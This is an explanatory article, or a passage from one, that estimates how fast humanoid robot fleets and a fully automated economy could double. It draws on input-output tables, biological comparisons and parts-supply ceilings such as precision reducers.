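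Suppose the fleet initially doubles in a year and the cost halves after every three doublings. Each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the one before: 12 months, 9.5, 7.6, 6 and so on. In general, after n doublings the next one takes T × 2^(−n/k), where T is the initial doubling time and k is the number of doublings it takes to halve the cost. The table shows how much the growth rate depends on k.

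| Doublings needed to halve cost (k) | Doubling time after 3 doublings | Doubling time after 9 doublings | Time for the fleet to grow 512-fold (9 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 months | less than a day | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 6 months | 1.5 months | 4.2 years |
| 5 | 8 months | 3.4 months | 5.5 years |
| Cost never falls | 12 months | 12 months | 9 years |

Taken literally, the median case produces infinitely many robots in less than five years, so something must stop the growth before then. Davidson and Hadshar consider energy the final limit. If robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, the planet could support 100 trillion of them. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings, since it is a billion times the number of humanoids that had ever been made when they wrote. They calculate that before the fleet reached that size,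 the doubling time would fall to a few days even if costs fell slowly, and to hours in their median case.

This extrapolation is much weaker than the estimate of the initial speed. Manufacturers would learn a lot about making humanoids from building the first million, but very little about making steel, which the world already produces in enormous quantities. Some processes also have little room to improve. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, a ratio that has barely changed in decades. And cheaper equipment doesn't necessarily make factories faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any type of capital that improves more slowly than robots could hold back the whole system. A few halvings of the doubling time are plausible, but there is little reason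 to trust the curve for 30 doublings.

### What biology says about top speed

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the fastest doubling that any technology might allow. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and a population can double in about a day in ideal conditions, because eggs become adults in a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Rats, the more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that robots could double in days or weeks at the fastest.

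A LessWrong commenter objected that this reasoning gives a *lower* bound on the top speed. Evolution produced one way to replicate quickly, and engineers might find a faster one, just as they built vehicles that are faster than cheetahs. The objection is logically sound, because an example of fast replication doesn't rule out faster replication. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman makes the more modest claim that biology shows replication can be much faster than it is in today's industry.

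Even that claim needs care when applied to factories. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, just as von Neumann's machine draws on a sea of spare parts, so they don't have to do anything like smelting ore or making chips. Algae are a better comparison because they grow from light, air, water and minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, move energy over long distances or form large, stable structures. A fast-breeding organism would help industry only if it could also build the machines industry needs, and neither flies nor algae show that this is possible.

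Physics doesn't set a simple speed limit in place of the biological one. The physicist Jeremy England proposed an inequality that many read as a limit on how fast anything can replicate, given the heat it releases. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that the inequality sets no such limit.

Detailed engineering designs would be better evidence, but they are scarce. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* identifies only one public example that explicitly assumes abundant AI labour, Binder's design for a solar power system that could double in weeks. Binder warns that robots and chips need longer supply chains and could multiply more slowly, so the design doesn't show that a whole robot economy could double that quickly.

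### The trouble with using today's prices

Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the initial speed both measure machines in money, and the payback estimate depends especially heavily on today's prices. It assumes that anyone with $100,000 can buy another robot, which is reasonable for one extra robot but not if everyone tries to double their fleet at once.

Suppose a robot lasts three years and earns $240,000 a year. Ignoring interest and running costs, a buyer could pay up to $720,000 for it without losing money. If a shortage of one part limited production, bidding could push the price toward that level. At $720,000, payback would take three years instead of five months, and factories would make no more robots than before. The high price would give suppliers a strong reason to expand, but they would need time and machinery. Denain and Rivière, for example, estimate that the supply of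 precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year.

Binder expects this kind of squeeze if AI suddenly becomes able to do human work. Investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise at first, and machine tools would be in short supply. Despite the six-week payback on his robot, he estimates that the first doubling of the economy's total output would take several years.

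Prices could also mislead in the other direction, by making doubling look slower than it physically could be. The $240,000 is based on what human workers earn while capable robots are scarce. Once there were hundreds of millions of robots, their work would sell for less, and payback would take longer even if factories could still copy themselves just as quickly. Estimating a physical doubling time requires knowing what each industry needs from the others to expand, such as how much steel goes into a machine tool, how much electricity it takes to make the steel, and how much machinery goes into a power station.

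## How fast can a whole automated economy copy itself?

Governments compile input-output tables, which show what every industry in a country buys from every other industry in a year, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Damon Binder used both kinds of table to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's production methods.

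The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise again. The steel forecast is some evidence that the method works, since the economy was switching from war to peace at the time, but nobody has tested it on an economy that doubles every year.

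### The balance equation

Let x be the list of yearly outputs, with one number for each industry. Everything the industries make in a year goes to one of these uses:

- Materials used up. The matrix A gives the amount of each good that an industry uses up per unit of its own output.
- Replacement of worn-out capital. The matrix D gives the amount of each good that an industry needs each year to replace worn-out buildings and equipment, again per unit of output.
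- New capital. The matrix B gives the stock of each good that an industry must own to produce one unit a year. If output rises at a rate dx/dt, industries must add B(dx/dt) to their capital each year.
- Household consumption, c, and exports, e.

These uses must add up to total output:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c + e

To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets c and e to zero, so that industries reinvest everything. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, and the equation becomes

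(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is the output that remains after industries have replaced what they used up and wore out. The right side is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate g. Rearranging gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

So x is a mix of outputs that the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B scales without changing its proportions. This mix is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the scaling factor, 1/g, is its eigenvalue. If the economy can make more than it uses up, every entry in the matrix is zero or positive. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then guarantees that the largest eigenvalue belongs to a mix with no negative outputs. Other eigenvalues generally require an industry to produce a negative amount, which is impossible. The von Neumann growth rate is therefore 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is named after John von Neumann, who also worked out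 how a machine could copy itself.

### An economy with two goods

Suppose an economy makes only machines and power. Making one machine a year uses 0.2 units of power and requires 1 machine as capital. Producing one unit of power a year uses up 0.1 machines in upkeep and requires 4 machines as capital.

For every machine made per year, power stations must supply 0.2 units of power. Their upkeep takes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 machines, which leaves 0.98 for expansion. The capital in use is 1 machine in the factory and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 machines in power stations, or 1.8 in total. So

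g = 0.98/1.8 = 0.54 a year

and the economy doubles in 0.693/0.54 = 1.3 years. The largest eigenvalue is 1.8/0.98, or about 1.84 years.

If power stations needed half as much capital, the total would be 1.4 machines and growth would rise to 0.98/1.4 = 0.70 a year, a doubling time of one year. Halving their upkeep instead would raise growth only from 0.54 to 0.55. In this example, growth depends far more on how much capital an industry ties up than on how much it wears out.

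No other mix of machines and power can sustain faster growth. If a unit of power is worth 2.28 machines, a factory with a capital of 1 machine that makes one machine a year has 1 − 0.2 × 2.28 = 0.54 machines left after subtracting the power it uses. A power station with a capital of 4 machines that produces one unit a year has 2.28 − 0.1 = 2.18 machines left after upkeep, which is also 0.54 per machine of capital. Both industries earn the same return, so moving capital from one to the other can't make the total grow faster. An economy with the wrong mix grows more slowly because it has power it can't use or machines it can't run.

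### The data behind the calculation

Binder took matrix A from the 2017 US tables, the latest detailed set, which cover 398 industries. For B and D, Binder combined official estimates of each industry's capital with a breakdown by about 60 asset types, such as trucks, computers and warehouses. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year, and structures lose 2–4%. Private buildings and equipment came to about $27 trillion. Binder added roads, water systems and public power, which private industry also relies on, bringing the total to about $34 trillion.

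Most plants could produce more with the equipment they have. If a plant doubled its output by running more hours, it would need half as much capital per unit of output, so Binder adjusts B using US Census surveys of plant capacity. The matrix A stays the same, because a tonne of steel takes the same ore and energy however many hours the mill runs. Emergency utilisation means running around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic breaks for maintenance. The surveys cover only manufacturing, so the adjustments for mining, power and construction rely on rougher data.

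Running machines harder might also wear them out faster, which the official depreciation rates don't capture. Binder calculates that if wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate at emergency utilisation would be only about 0.025 a year lower.

### Replacing workers with robots and computers

If robots and AI did all the work for free, US industry could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year at current utilisation. To include the cost of the robots and AI, Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry to the other 398 industries. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time workers, who each cost $70,000 a year. An industry therefore needs about $0.10 of robots for every dollar it now spends each year on physical labour.

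For computing, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 calculations per second are enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times as many. Since it can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while people work about 2,000, one server could replace about 130 workers. The server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000, or about $0.05 for each dollar of annual labour replaced.

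The table gives the growth rates before construction delays, with the doubling times in brackets.

| Utilisation | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
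| Emergency | 0.85 (0.81 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of every week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, since some downtime is unavoidable. Poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays would together lower the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.59.

The expected cost of robots and computing makes little difference to how fast the economy can copy itself, because they are a small part of what it has to build. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up 19.5%, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, compared with 1.1% today.

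Binder also writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing wouldn't affect growth significantly. That seems too strong, because the table shows growth falling by about 40%. A tenfold increase may also be too small a test for computing, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. Still, an economy that doubled every two years would grow far faster than any large economy does now.

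### Other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Ireland and the United Kingdom gave much higher rates than the rest, but Binder excluded them because of problems with their data. Rates for the other 16 ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54, which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.3 years.

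The US figure in this comparison was also 0.54, down from 0.61 with the detailed tables. Binder attributes the gap to the coarser tables, which average fast-growing and slow-growing industries together, and expects detailed tables to raise the other countries' rates too. The similar results make it unlikely that something specific to US industry explains the one-year doubling time. But these countries use much of the same technology and similar accounting methods, so an error in the approach could affect all their results.

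China isn't in the OECD, so the analysis omits the country that makes most of the world's humanoids. Binder thinks developing countries might have higher growth rates because they use more labour and less capital, but found no tables detailed enough to check.

### Other production methods

Companies chose today's production methods when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. With plentiful robots and capital that could double in a year, they would choose differently. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow as a result, using only methods that exist now or were once in use. Its central range is a doubling time of four to eight months.

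Binder is most confident about the savings from no longer providing for human workers. Eliminating offices, driver's cabs and payroll services raises growth at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 1.15 a year before delays. With construction delays that AI has shortened, growth rises from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. The other Part 3 results below also include these delays.

Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. An economy that doubles every year for 30 years grows a billionfold, so a machine built to last that long is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. It would be better to build a flimsier machine and use the savings to expand. How far this could go is very uncertain. Binder took the limits for each type of equipment from engineering estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which were not based on measurements.

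The other gains come from better management and using more labour. Plants at the 90th percentile of productivity make about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant in their industry, and Binder assumes that AI could close a third of that gap. Robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace, so using more robots and simpler machinery would often be cheaper. Together, the four changes raise growth to 1.28 a year, or 1.41 with the most optimistic assumptions about durability. Binder cautions that the estimate of the labour effect extrapolates from studies of small wage changes to a collapse in the price of labour.

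Old industrial records can help estimate how much faster an economy could grow if labour were plentiful. US input-output tables go back to 1947, and the growth rate calculated from them has more than halved since then because factories have replaced workers with machinery. That made sense when labour was scarce, but a robot economy might be better off with an old steel mill that needs fifty workers than a new one that needs five, if the old design needed less capital per tonne.

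Binder found 97 goods comparable across the decades and used a program to pick the cheapest recipe for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. With the choice limited to goods that have a reliable physical measure, such as tonnes of metal, growth was 1.12 a year, including the savings from not providing for human workers. Using all 97 goods, together with better management and less durable equipment, raised growth to 1.69–1.84. These higher figures are less reliable because some of the additional comparisons depend on inflation-adjusted sales. An economy using the older methods would also need more robots per unit of output, so a shortage of robots would hurt it more.

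A commenter on Part 3 proposed a more radical change, making everything smaller. Many industrial processes run N times faster when the equipment is N times smaller, and the commenter estimated that a machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. The commenter noted that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule. Chip factories and power grids would be hard to shrink.

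### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at the von Neumann rate only once it has the right mix of industries. The United States has too much capital in housing, shops and services and too little in machinery and metals.

The economy with two goods shows why changing the mix takes time. Suppose it starts by making 1 machine and 1 unit of power a year. Households use 0.8 units of power and never use more, while the machine factory uses the other 0.2. After upkeep, 0.9 machines a year are left for new factories and power stations. Machine output doubles in 1.4 years. But households use most of the power, so machine output has to grow sixfold before total power output doubles, which takes 3.4 years. The next two doublings of power output take 1.8 and 1.5 years, approaching the steady doubling time of 1.3 years.

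Binder modelled the real transition with 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides which plants to run and where to invest, and tries to reach the fastest-growing mix while keeping household consumption and net exports at today's level. The planner's final goal makes little difference to most of a long plan. Even someone who wanted as many shoes as possible would spend most of the plan building machinery and power stations, then switch to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because drivers on a long trip take the motorway even if it isn't on the direct route.

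In Binder's results, machinery and metals double within months. The United States makes so little of them, compared with what rapid growth requires, that a modest share of national investment can double their output. Power takes longer because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare investment relative to its size, and because each power station needs a lot of capital. The table shows how long the output of utilities, mainly electricity, takes to reach each multiple of today's level, not counting construction delays.

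| Utilities output | Current utilisation | Emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times today's | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The emergency figures are optimistic for the first years. Plants would have to run around the clock while there were still very few robots to staff the extra shifts. The model also assumes that automation is mature from the start, whereas real companies would have to learn to build and run the new factories. But industry may already have shifted towards robots and machinery by the time AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

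Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save only a few months. People still need most of them, and it is hard to turn a house into part of a factory.

### How many robots, and how soon?

At emergency utilisation, the model's US robot fleet grows from almost nothing to more than 20 million around year 4 and hundreds of millions by year 8, eventually doubling about once a year. If each robot replaces four full-time workers, 20 million would do the work of 80 million people, about six times the number employed in US manufacturing in 2022. Yet at $30,000 each, they would cost $600 billion, less than 2% of the $34 trillion of capital that Binder started with. Energy and raw materials limit growth in the model much more than robots do.

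This isn't much faster than the human-built scenario based on Denain and Rivière's figures, which reaches a billion humanoids worldwide seven and a half to nine years after a demand shock. So for most of the first decade, self-replication may matter more for sustaining the fleet's growth than for speeding it up.

### How much would people reinvest?

Faster growth leaves less for people to consume in the short run. At emergency utilisation and ignoring construction delays, utilities double in 2.6 years if the economy invests half its output, 3.8 years if it invests 30%, and just under six years if it invests 20%. The 20% rate is close to present behaviour, since Americans consume about four-fifths of what the country produces, according to Binder. Investing more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth further, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

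The 2.4-year doubling time assumes consumption stays at today's level. As output grows, the economy would have to invest more than 60% of it by year 2 and nearly 90% by year 4. A government might manage this in an arms race, but voters would probably want some of the new wealth sooner.

Once the economy has the right mix, growth is roughly proportional to the share of output it reinvests. If it reinvested half, the economy would double about every 20 months, and so would the goods and services available to people. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two countries of equal size could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, then after two years the first would produce more than twice as much as the second.

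The build-out could also start with a small group of investors. In a simpler version of the transition, they put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of output, roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital, total production doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold only slightly more than doubles the time because the automated economy soon grows more from reinvesting its own output than from outside money.

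### If some work still needs people

All of these results assume full automation of the industries that make capital goods. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is a fair criticism, because we can't use a von Neumann growth rate to predict when robots will be able to install a furnace or repair a machine tool.

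The economists Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth slowly, because the tasks left to people limit total output even when machines do most tasks. Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it needed more workers. But this requires almost everyone to be able and willing to do the remaining work. If that work were maintaining chipmaking equipment, for example, growth could slow much sooner.

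### What the tables can hide

A recipe based on the average plant in 2017 leaves out future improvements, which makes the growth rates too low. It can also leave out difficulties that arise only when an industry grows very fast. Most plants in the data had years to fix production problems and find reliable suppliers, while an economy that doubles every year would always have about half its capacity in plants less than a year old. The calculation also assumes that American industry could make imported goods by its own methods, even where it has little experience making them.

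Measuring everything in dollars need not distort the growth rate. Suppose the price of power doubles in the economy with two goods. A machine then uses twice as many dollars of power, but each dollar of power needs half as much upkeep and half as much capital, so growth is still 0.98/1.8, or 0.54 a year. This works only if each category contains a single product that sells at one price. A coarse table counts both precision machine tools and lawn mowers as machinery, although a dollar spent on one buys something very different from a dollar spent on the other.

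Even the detailed calculation uses coarse data for capital. Official figures give capital stocks for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder assigns every industry in a group the same amount of capital per dollar of output. Broad categories made growth look slower in the tests with 45 and 71 industries, but they could also make it look faster. If growth requires much more of a product that needs far more capital than the others in its group, the group average will understate the capital required and make growth look too fast.

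Computer chips could be a bottleneck. When a reader asked whether chip production would hold everything back, Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed and that a larger industry could make up for long lead times. Binder also acknowledged that a larger category might hide a bottleneck and said a detailed investigation was still to be done.

There was no official recipe for the robots themselves, so Binder assembled one from 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment, and assumed that a robot factory needs as much capital as a car plant. A precision reducer therefore counts as ordinary machinery, and the magnets in a robot's motors have no separate entry. The calculated growth rate would be the same whether today's suppliers could make reducers for 500,000 humanoids a year or for 50 million.

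## Which factories and parts would run short first?

Even with unlimited money, a robot maker has to wait for buildings, production lines and parts. Denain and Rivière estimated how long new factories would take and how many robots today's part makers could supply. They assumed human engineers, managers and workers would run the expansion, so their figures apply to the years before robots build many robots.

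### How long does a new factory take?

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider it one of the better comparisons for a humanoid robot factory, because car assembly is mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most factory work is. A new plant in China usually takes 10–12 months, and they think 6–9 months is realistic if demand is huge and money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more. Much of the work comes after the building is up, when the owner must install and test precision equipment, develop the production process and find people who can run it.

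In the West, refitting a car plant is quicker than building a new one. A refit takes an estimated 6–10 months. One cited example is Ford's plant in Louisville, which has 3 million square feet of floor space, and its switch from combustion to electric vehicles in 8–10 months. In China, a refit saves little time because a new plant can be ready just as soon.

If a demand shock came at the end of 2027, new Chinese plants could start production in the second half of 2028, but new Western plants could not start before about 2030. By the end of 2030, Chinese builders could finish four rounds of nine-month projects, applying what they learned from each round to the next. Western builders would have time for one round of new plants or several rounds of refits.

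### Floor space and staff for 10 million humanoids a year

The estimate of floor space starts from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory in Salem, Oregon, which Agility Robotics designed to make over 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assumed that the plant could really make 60% of that:

10,000 × 0.6 / 70,000 = about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year

At this density, making 10 million humanoids a year would require around 110 million square feet of factory space, which the paper compares to 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Each factory would take about 2,000 people to build, or 40,000 if all 20 were built at once.

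RoboFab makes 150–500 robots a year, so the assumed density is 12 to 40 times what the plant has achieved. But car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, and a humanoid takes up much less room than a car. The assumed density is believable for final assembly, but outside suppliers of motors, gearboxes and other parts would need their own floor space.

The staffing estimate looks less reliable. Battery plants employ about as many people to run them as to build them, and car plants employ two or three times as many, which gives 40,000–120,000 staff for the 20 factories. But RoboFab's planned staff is 500 people, and with the same number of staff per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière point out that large plants would need fewer people per robot, but output per worker would have to be more than six times RoboFab's to bring the total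 down to 120,000.

Even 800,000 workers is a small number compared with the 13 million in US manufacturing alone. Most of the jobs don't need advanced skills, so new staff could train while the plants were being built. Hiring would be a smaller problem for robot makers than the shortage of certain parts.

### How many robots could today's part makers supply?

For each part, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output by the number used in one humanoid. This gives the most humanoids that factories could make in a year if they got the entire world supply of that part. The part that allows the fewest humanoids limits production.

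The lowest ceilings belong to precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in this calculation needs six:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Suppliers make 2 million cycloidal reducers a year and each robot uses four, so this part also limits production to 500,000 robots a year. Suppliers make about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, and the ceiling of 1 million humanoids implies 12 per robot. The last column of the table shows how much output would have to grow to supply 10 million humanoids a year.

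| Part | What it does | Humanoids per year at current output | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gear down the motors in load-bearing joints such as the hips | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | Do the same in joints such as the elbows | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | Do the same where space is tight, as in wrists and fingers | 1 million | 10-fold |
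| Torque sensors | Measure the twisting force at a joint | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure a joint's angle | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong push or pull | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Ball screws and lead screws | Do the same for lighter loads | 2.5 million each | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | Calculate the commands for the motors | 3.75 million | 3-fold |
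| Servo motors | Move the joints and correct their position | 4.5 million | 2-fold |

A strain wave reducer shows why these parts are hard to make. The motor spins an elliptical plug inside a thin, flexible cup with teeth on the outside. The plug presses the cup against a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the ring has 202 teeth and the cup has 200, each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, or a hundredth of a turn, so the joint turns 100 times more slowly than the motor, with up to about 100 times the torque. AGMA (2025), a gear makers' association, gives ratios of 100:1 to 300:1 for these gears in industrial robots. The cup has to bend on every turn of the motor for years without cracking, and its teeth must fit the ring with almost no play.

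Cameras, bearings and batteries don't limit robot production because factories already make them in large numbers for phones, cars and machinery. The world makes 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras. Ten million a year, each with a 3-kilowatt-hour battery, would use 1.5% of the battery output.

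### How much to trust the ceilings

Humanoid makers will have to share the supply of parts with other buyers. The Robot Report's *Global robot growth causing shortages critical components* noted around 2017 that almost all collaborative robots, which are light arms that work near people, contain six or more precision gears, one for each axis of movement. If the 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025 also averaged six, they used about 3.6 million reducers, or a quarter of the combined output of cycloidal and strain wave types. If half of those were cycloidal, the remaining cycloidal reducers would be enough for only 50,000 humanoids of this design, about as many as makers will ship in 2026.

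Designers have some freedom to substitute one type of reducer for another. If all three types were interchangeable, the world's 17 million reducers would supply about 770,000 humanoids with 22 each. But nobody knows what a typical future humanoid will contain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says demand for robot parts is nearly impossible to estimate because there is no standard parts list and companies see no need to publish their own.

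The figure of 12 million strain wave reducers may be too high. IndustryWeek's *The Robotics Supply Chain Already Has Winners and Losers* attributes about 70% of strain wave and cycloidal reducers to two Japanese firms, Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco. If that is a share of units and the 12 million figure is right, the two firms would have to make nearly 10 million reducers a year. The website Live in the Future estimates Harmonic Drive's output at only several hundred thousand. The newsletter The Body Problem describes an emerging Chinese competitor that made just over 80,000 units in 2023. None of these sources is strong, but they are more consistent with one another than with the 12 million figure. If the true figure were 3 million, strain wave reducers would limit production to 250,000 humanoids a year, the lowest ceiling of any part.

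McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* also identifies strain wave reducers as the more worrying type. Making them requires dedicated tools, precise measuring equipment and long qualification tests, while cycloidal reducers are used more widely in industry and are easier to make in large numbers. This assessment is based on how hard it is to add capacity, which matters more than current output once a ramp-up has begun.

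By that standard, planetary roller screws are worse still, despite their higher ceiling. According to McKinsey, few companies make them, waits are long and they are hard to replace with other parts. Chinese firms are strong in rotary actuators, which combine a motor and its gearing, but lag in roller screws, according to OODA Loop's *Where China Leads and Lags in Humanoid Joint Architecture*. A robot maker can avoid roller screws by using rotary actuators at every joint, but then it needs more reducers. Production of six-axis force and torque sensors also scales slowly, because makers have to calibrate them precisely and have automated little of that work.

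### Are reducers really a bottleneck?

Precision reducers do not bottleneck the Western robotics supply chain, according to *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026), a paper that Emerson Alden and Amelia Michael wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. This seems to contradict Denain and Rivière, but the disagreement is mostly about scope.

Alden and Michael studied the existing market for industrial robots and found that robot makers can usually buy the major components from the United States, Japan, Europe or other allied suppliers, so China can't cut off the supply. Amelia Michael reports in *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics* that Harmonic Drive Systems, the largest maker of strain wave reducers, runs its plants at 50% of capacity, so there is no shortage of that type now. Even 50,000 humanoids with 22 reducers each would use only about 6% of world output,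 based on Denain and Rivière's estimate of that output.

They asked what would happen if humanoid production rose to millions a year. Their ceilings count what suppliers make now, not what existing plants could make, so idle capacity could raise them. But even if every reducer maker could double its output without building anything, the ceiling would be only 1 million humanoids. If production doubles every nine months, as they assume for late 2027, it would pass the higher ceiling nine months after passing the original one.

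In one scenario, humanoid production would reach 500,000 a year around the end of 2028, even without a demand shock. An investor newsletter, Calypso Research's *Humanoid Robotics*, gives similar timing. In its near-term bull case, humanoid makers use about 40% of the world's capacity for strain wave reducers, and in its base case for 2028 they need more than all of it.

Different robot designs could ease this limit. Western humanoids tend to use high-ratio strain wave reducers, as Alden explains, while Chinese ones tend to use quasi-direct drives, which pair a large, high-torque motor with very little gearing. These drives avoid expensive precision reducers but need bigger magnets. If manufacturers used them widely, they could build well over 500,000 humanoids a year with today's reducer output, so the ceiling applies mainly to designs that rely on precision reducers.

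### What dexterous hands would add

Denain and Rivière based their parts list, which includes 22 reducers, on a fairly cheap humanoid with simple hands. They warn that a robot as complex as Tesla's latest Optimus could need three or more times as many reducers. They give about 50 actuators per hand, but McKinsey counts 50 in both hands together, plus 28 in the body. McKinsey's count fits a threefold increase better, since adding one reducer for each of 50 hand actuators would raise the total from 22 to 72.

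The number of humanoids that can be built also depends on the type of reducer in their hands. If all 50 hand actuators used strain wave reducers, each robot would need 62, and 12 million reducers a year would be enough for about 190,000 humanoids instead of 1 million. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than arms and legs do, so existing production lines may not be suitable.

Many robots could do without such hands. Warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and the company Physical Intelligence has got robots to do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. In a factory designed for robots, engineers could also mount tools directly on the arms. The most dexterous humanoids might then be a minority of the fleet, kept for household work, repairs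 and workplaces built for people.

### How fast can reducer makers expand?

Around 2017, a surge in orders from makers of industrial robots forced Harmonic Drive to lengthen its delivery times, according to The Robot Report. The company now has spare capacity, which suggests that supply can catch up within several years. That spare capacity may also make established firms wary of building more. McKinsey describes a standoff in which suppliers won't invest in dedicated production lines without large orders for years ahead, and humanoid makers can't promise those orders. A demand shock would presumably end the standoff.

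Chinese firms are more willing to expand. The Body Problem reports that Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share of China's strain wave reducer market since 2018. Michael found that its share of the reducers supplied to Universal Robots, a Danish maker of collaborative arms, rose from about 13% to about 31% in a single year. This shows that new suppliers can meet the standards of an established foreign customer. But *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025) reports that Chinese robotics firms still depend on foreign machine tools. A rush to build reducer plants would therefore put pressure on foreign toolmakers next.

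Car-part makers are also entering the robot parts business. McKinsey describes one large supplier that signed three humanoid actuator partnerships in five months, and Bosch is working on components and motors with the robot maker Neura Robotics. But the publicly known volumes are small. Live in the Future reports that Hyundai Mobis, which would supply Boston Dynamics, plans to make 350,000 actuators, enough for 12,500 robots with 28 joints each.

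Denain and Rivière think current expansion plans will at least double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock. Reducer makers don't need clean rooms, and they work to tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres required in chipmaking. Chinese suppliers also accept low margins, and they can revise designs quickly because they are close to their customers.

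A 10-fold increase in output seems achievable, but a 30-fold increase would be difficult. If output has already doubled when the shock arrives at the end of 2027, and makers spend most of 2028 building plants, output would then have to grow 2.2-fold in each of the next two years to reach 10 times today's level, or 3.9-fold a year to reach 30 times. For comparison, US fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War.

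### The resulting range for 2030

Combining the factory and reducer estimates, Denain and Rivière consider these humanoid production rates possible at the end of 2030, three years after a demand shock:

- 1.5–3 million a year is clearly achievable. Existing expansion plans for reducers would be about enough.
- 5–10 million a year is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on schedule.
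- More than 15 million a year would require unusual luck, especially with reducers, and probably robots with simple hands.

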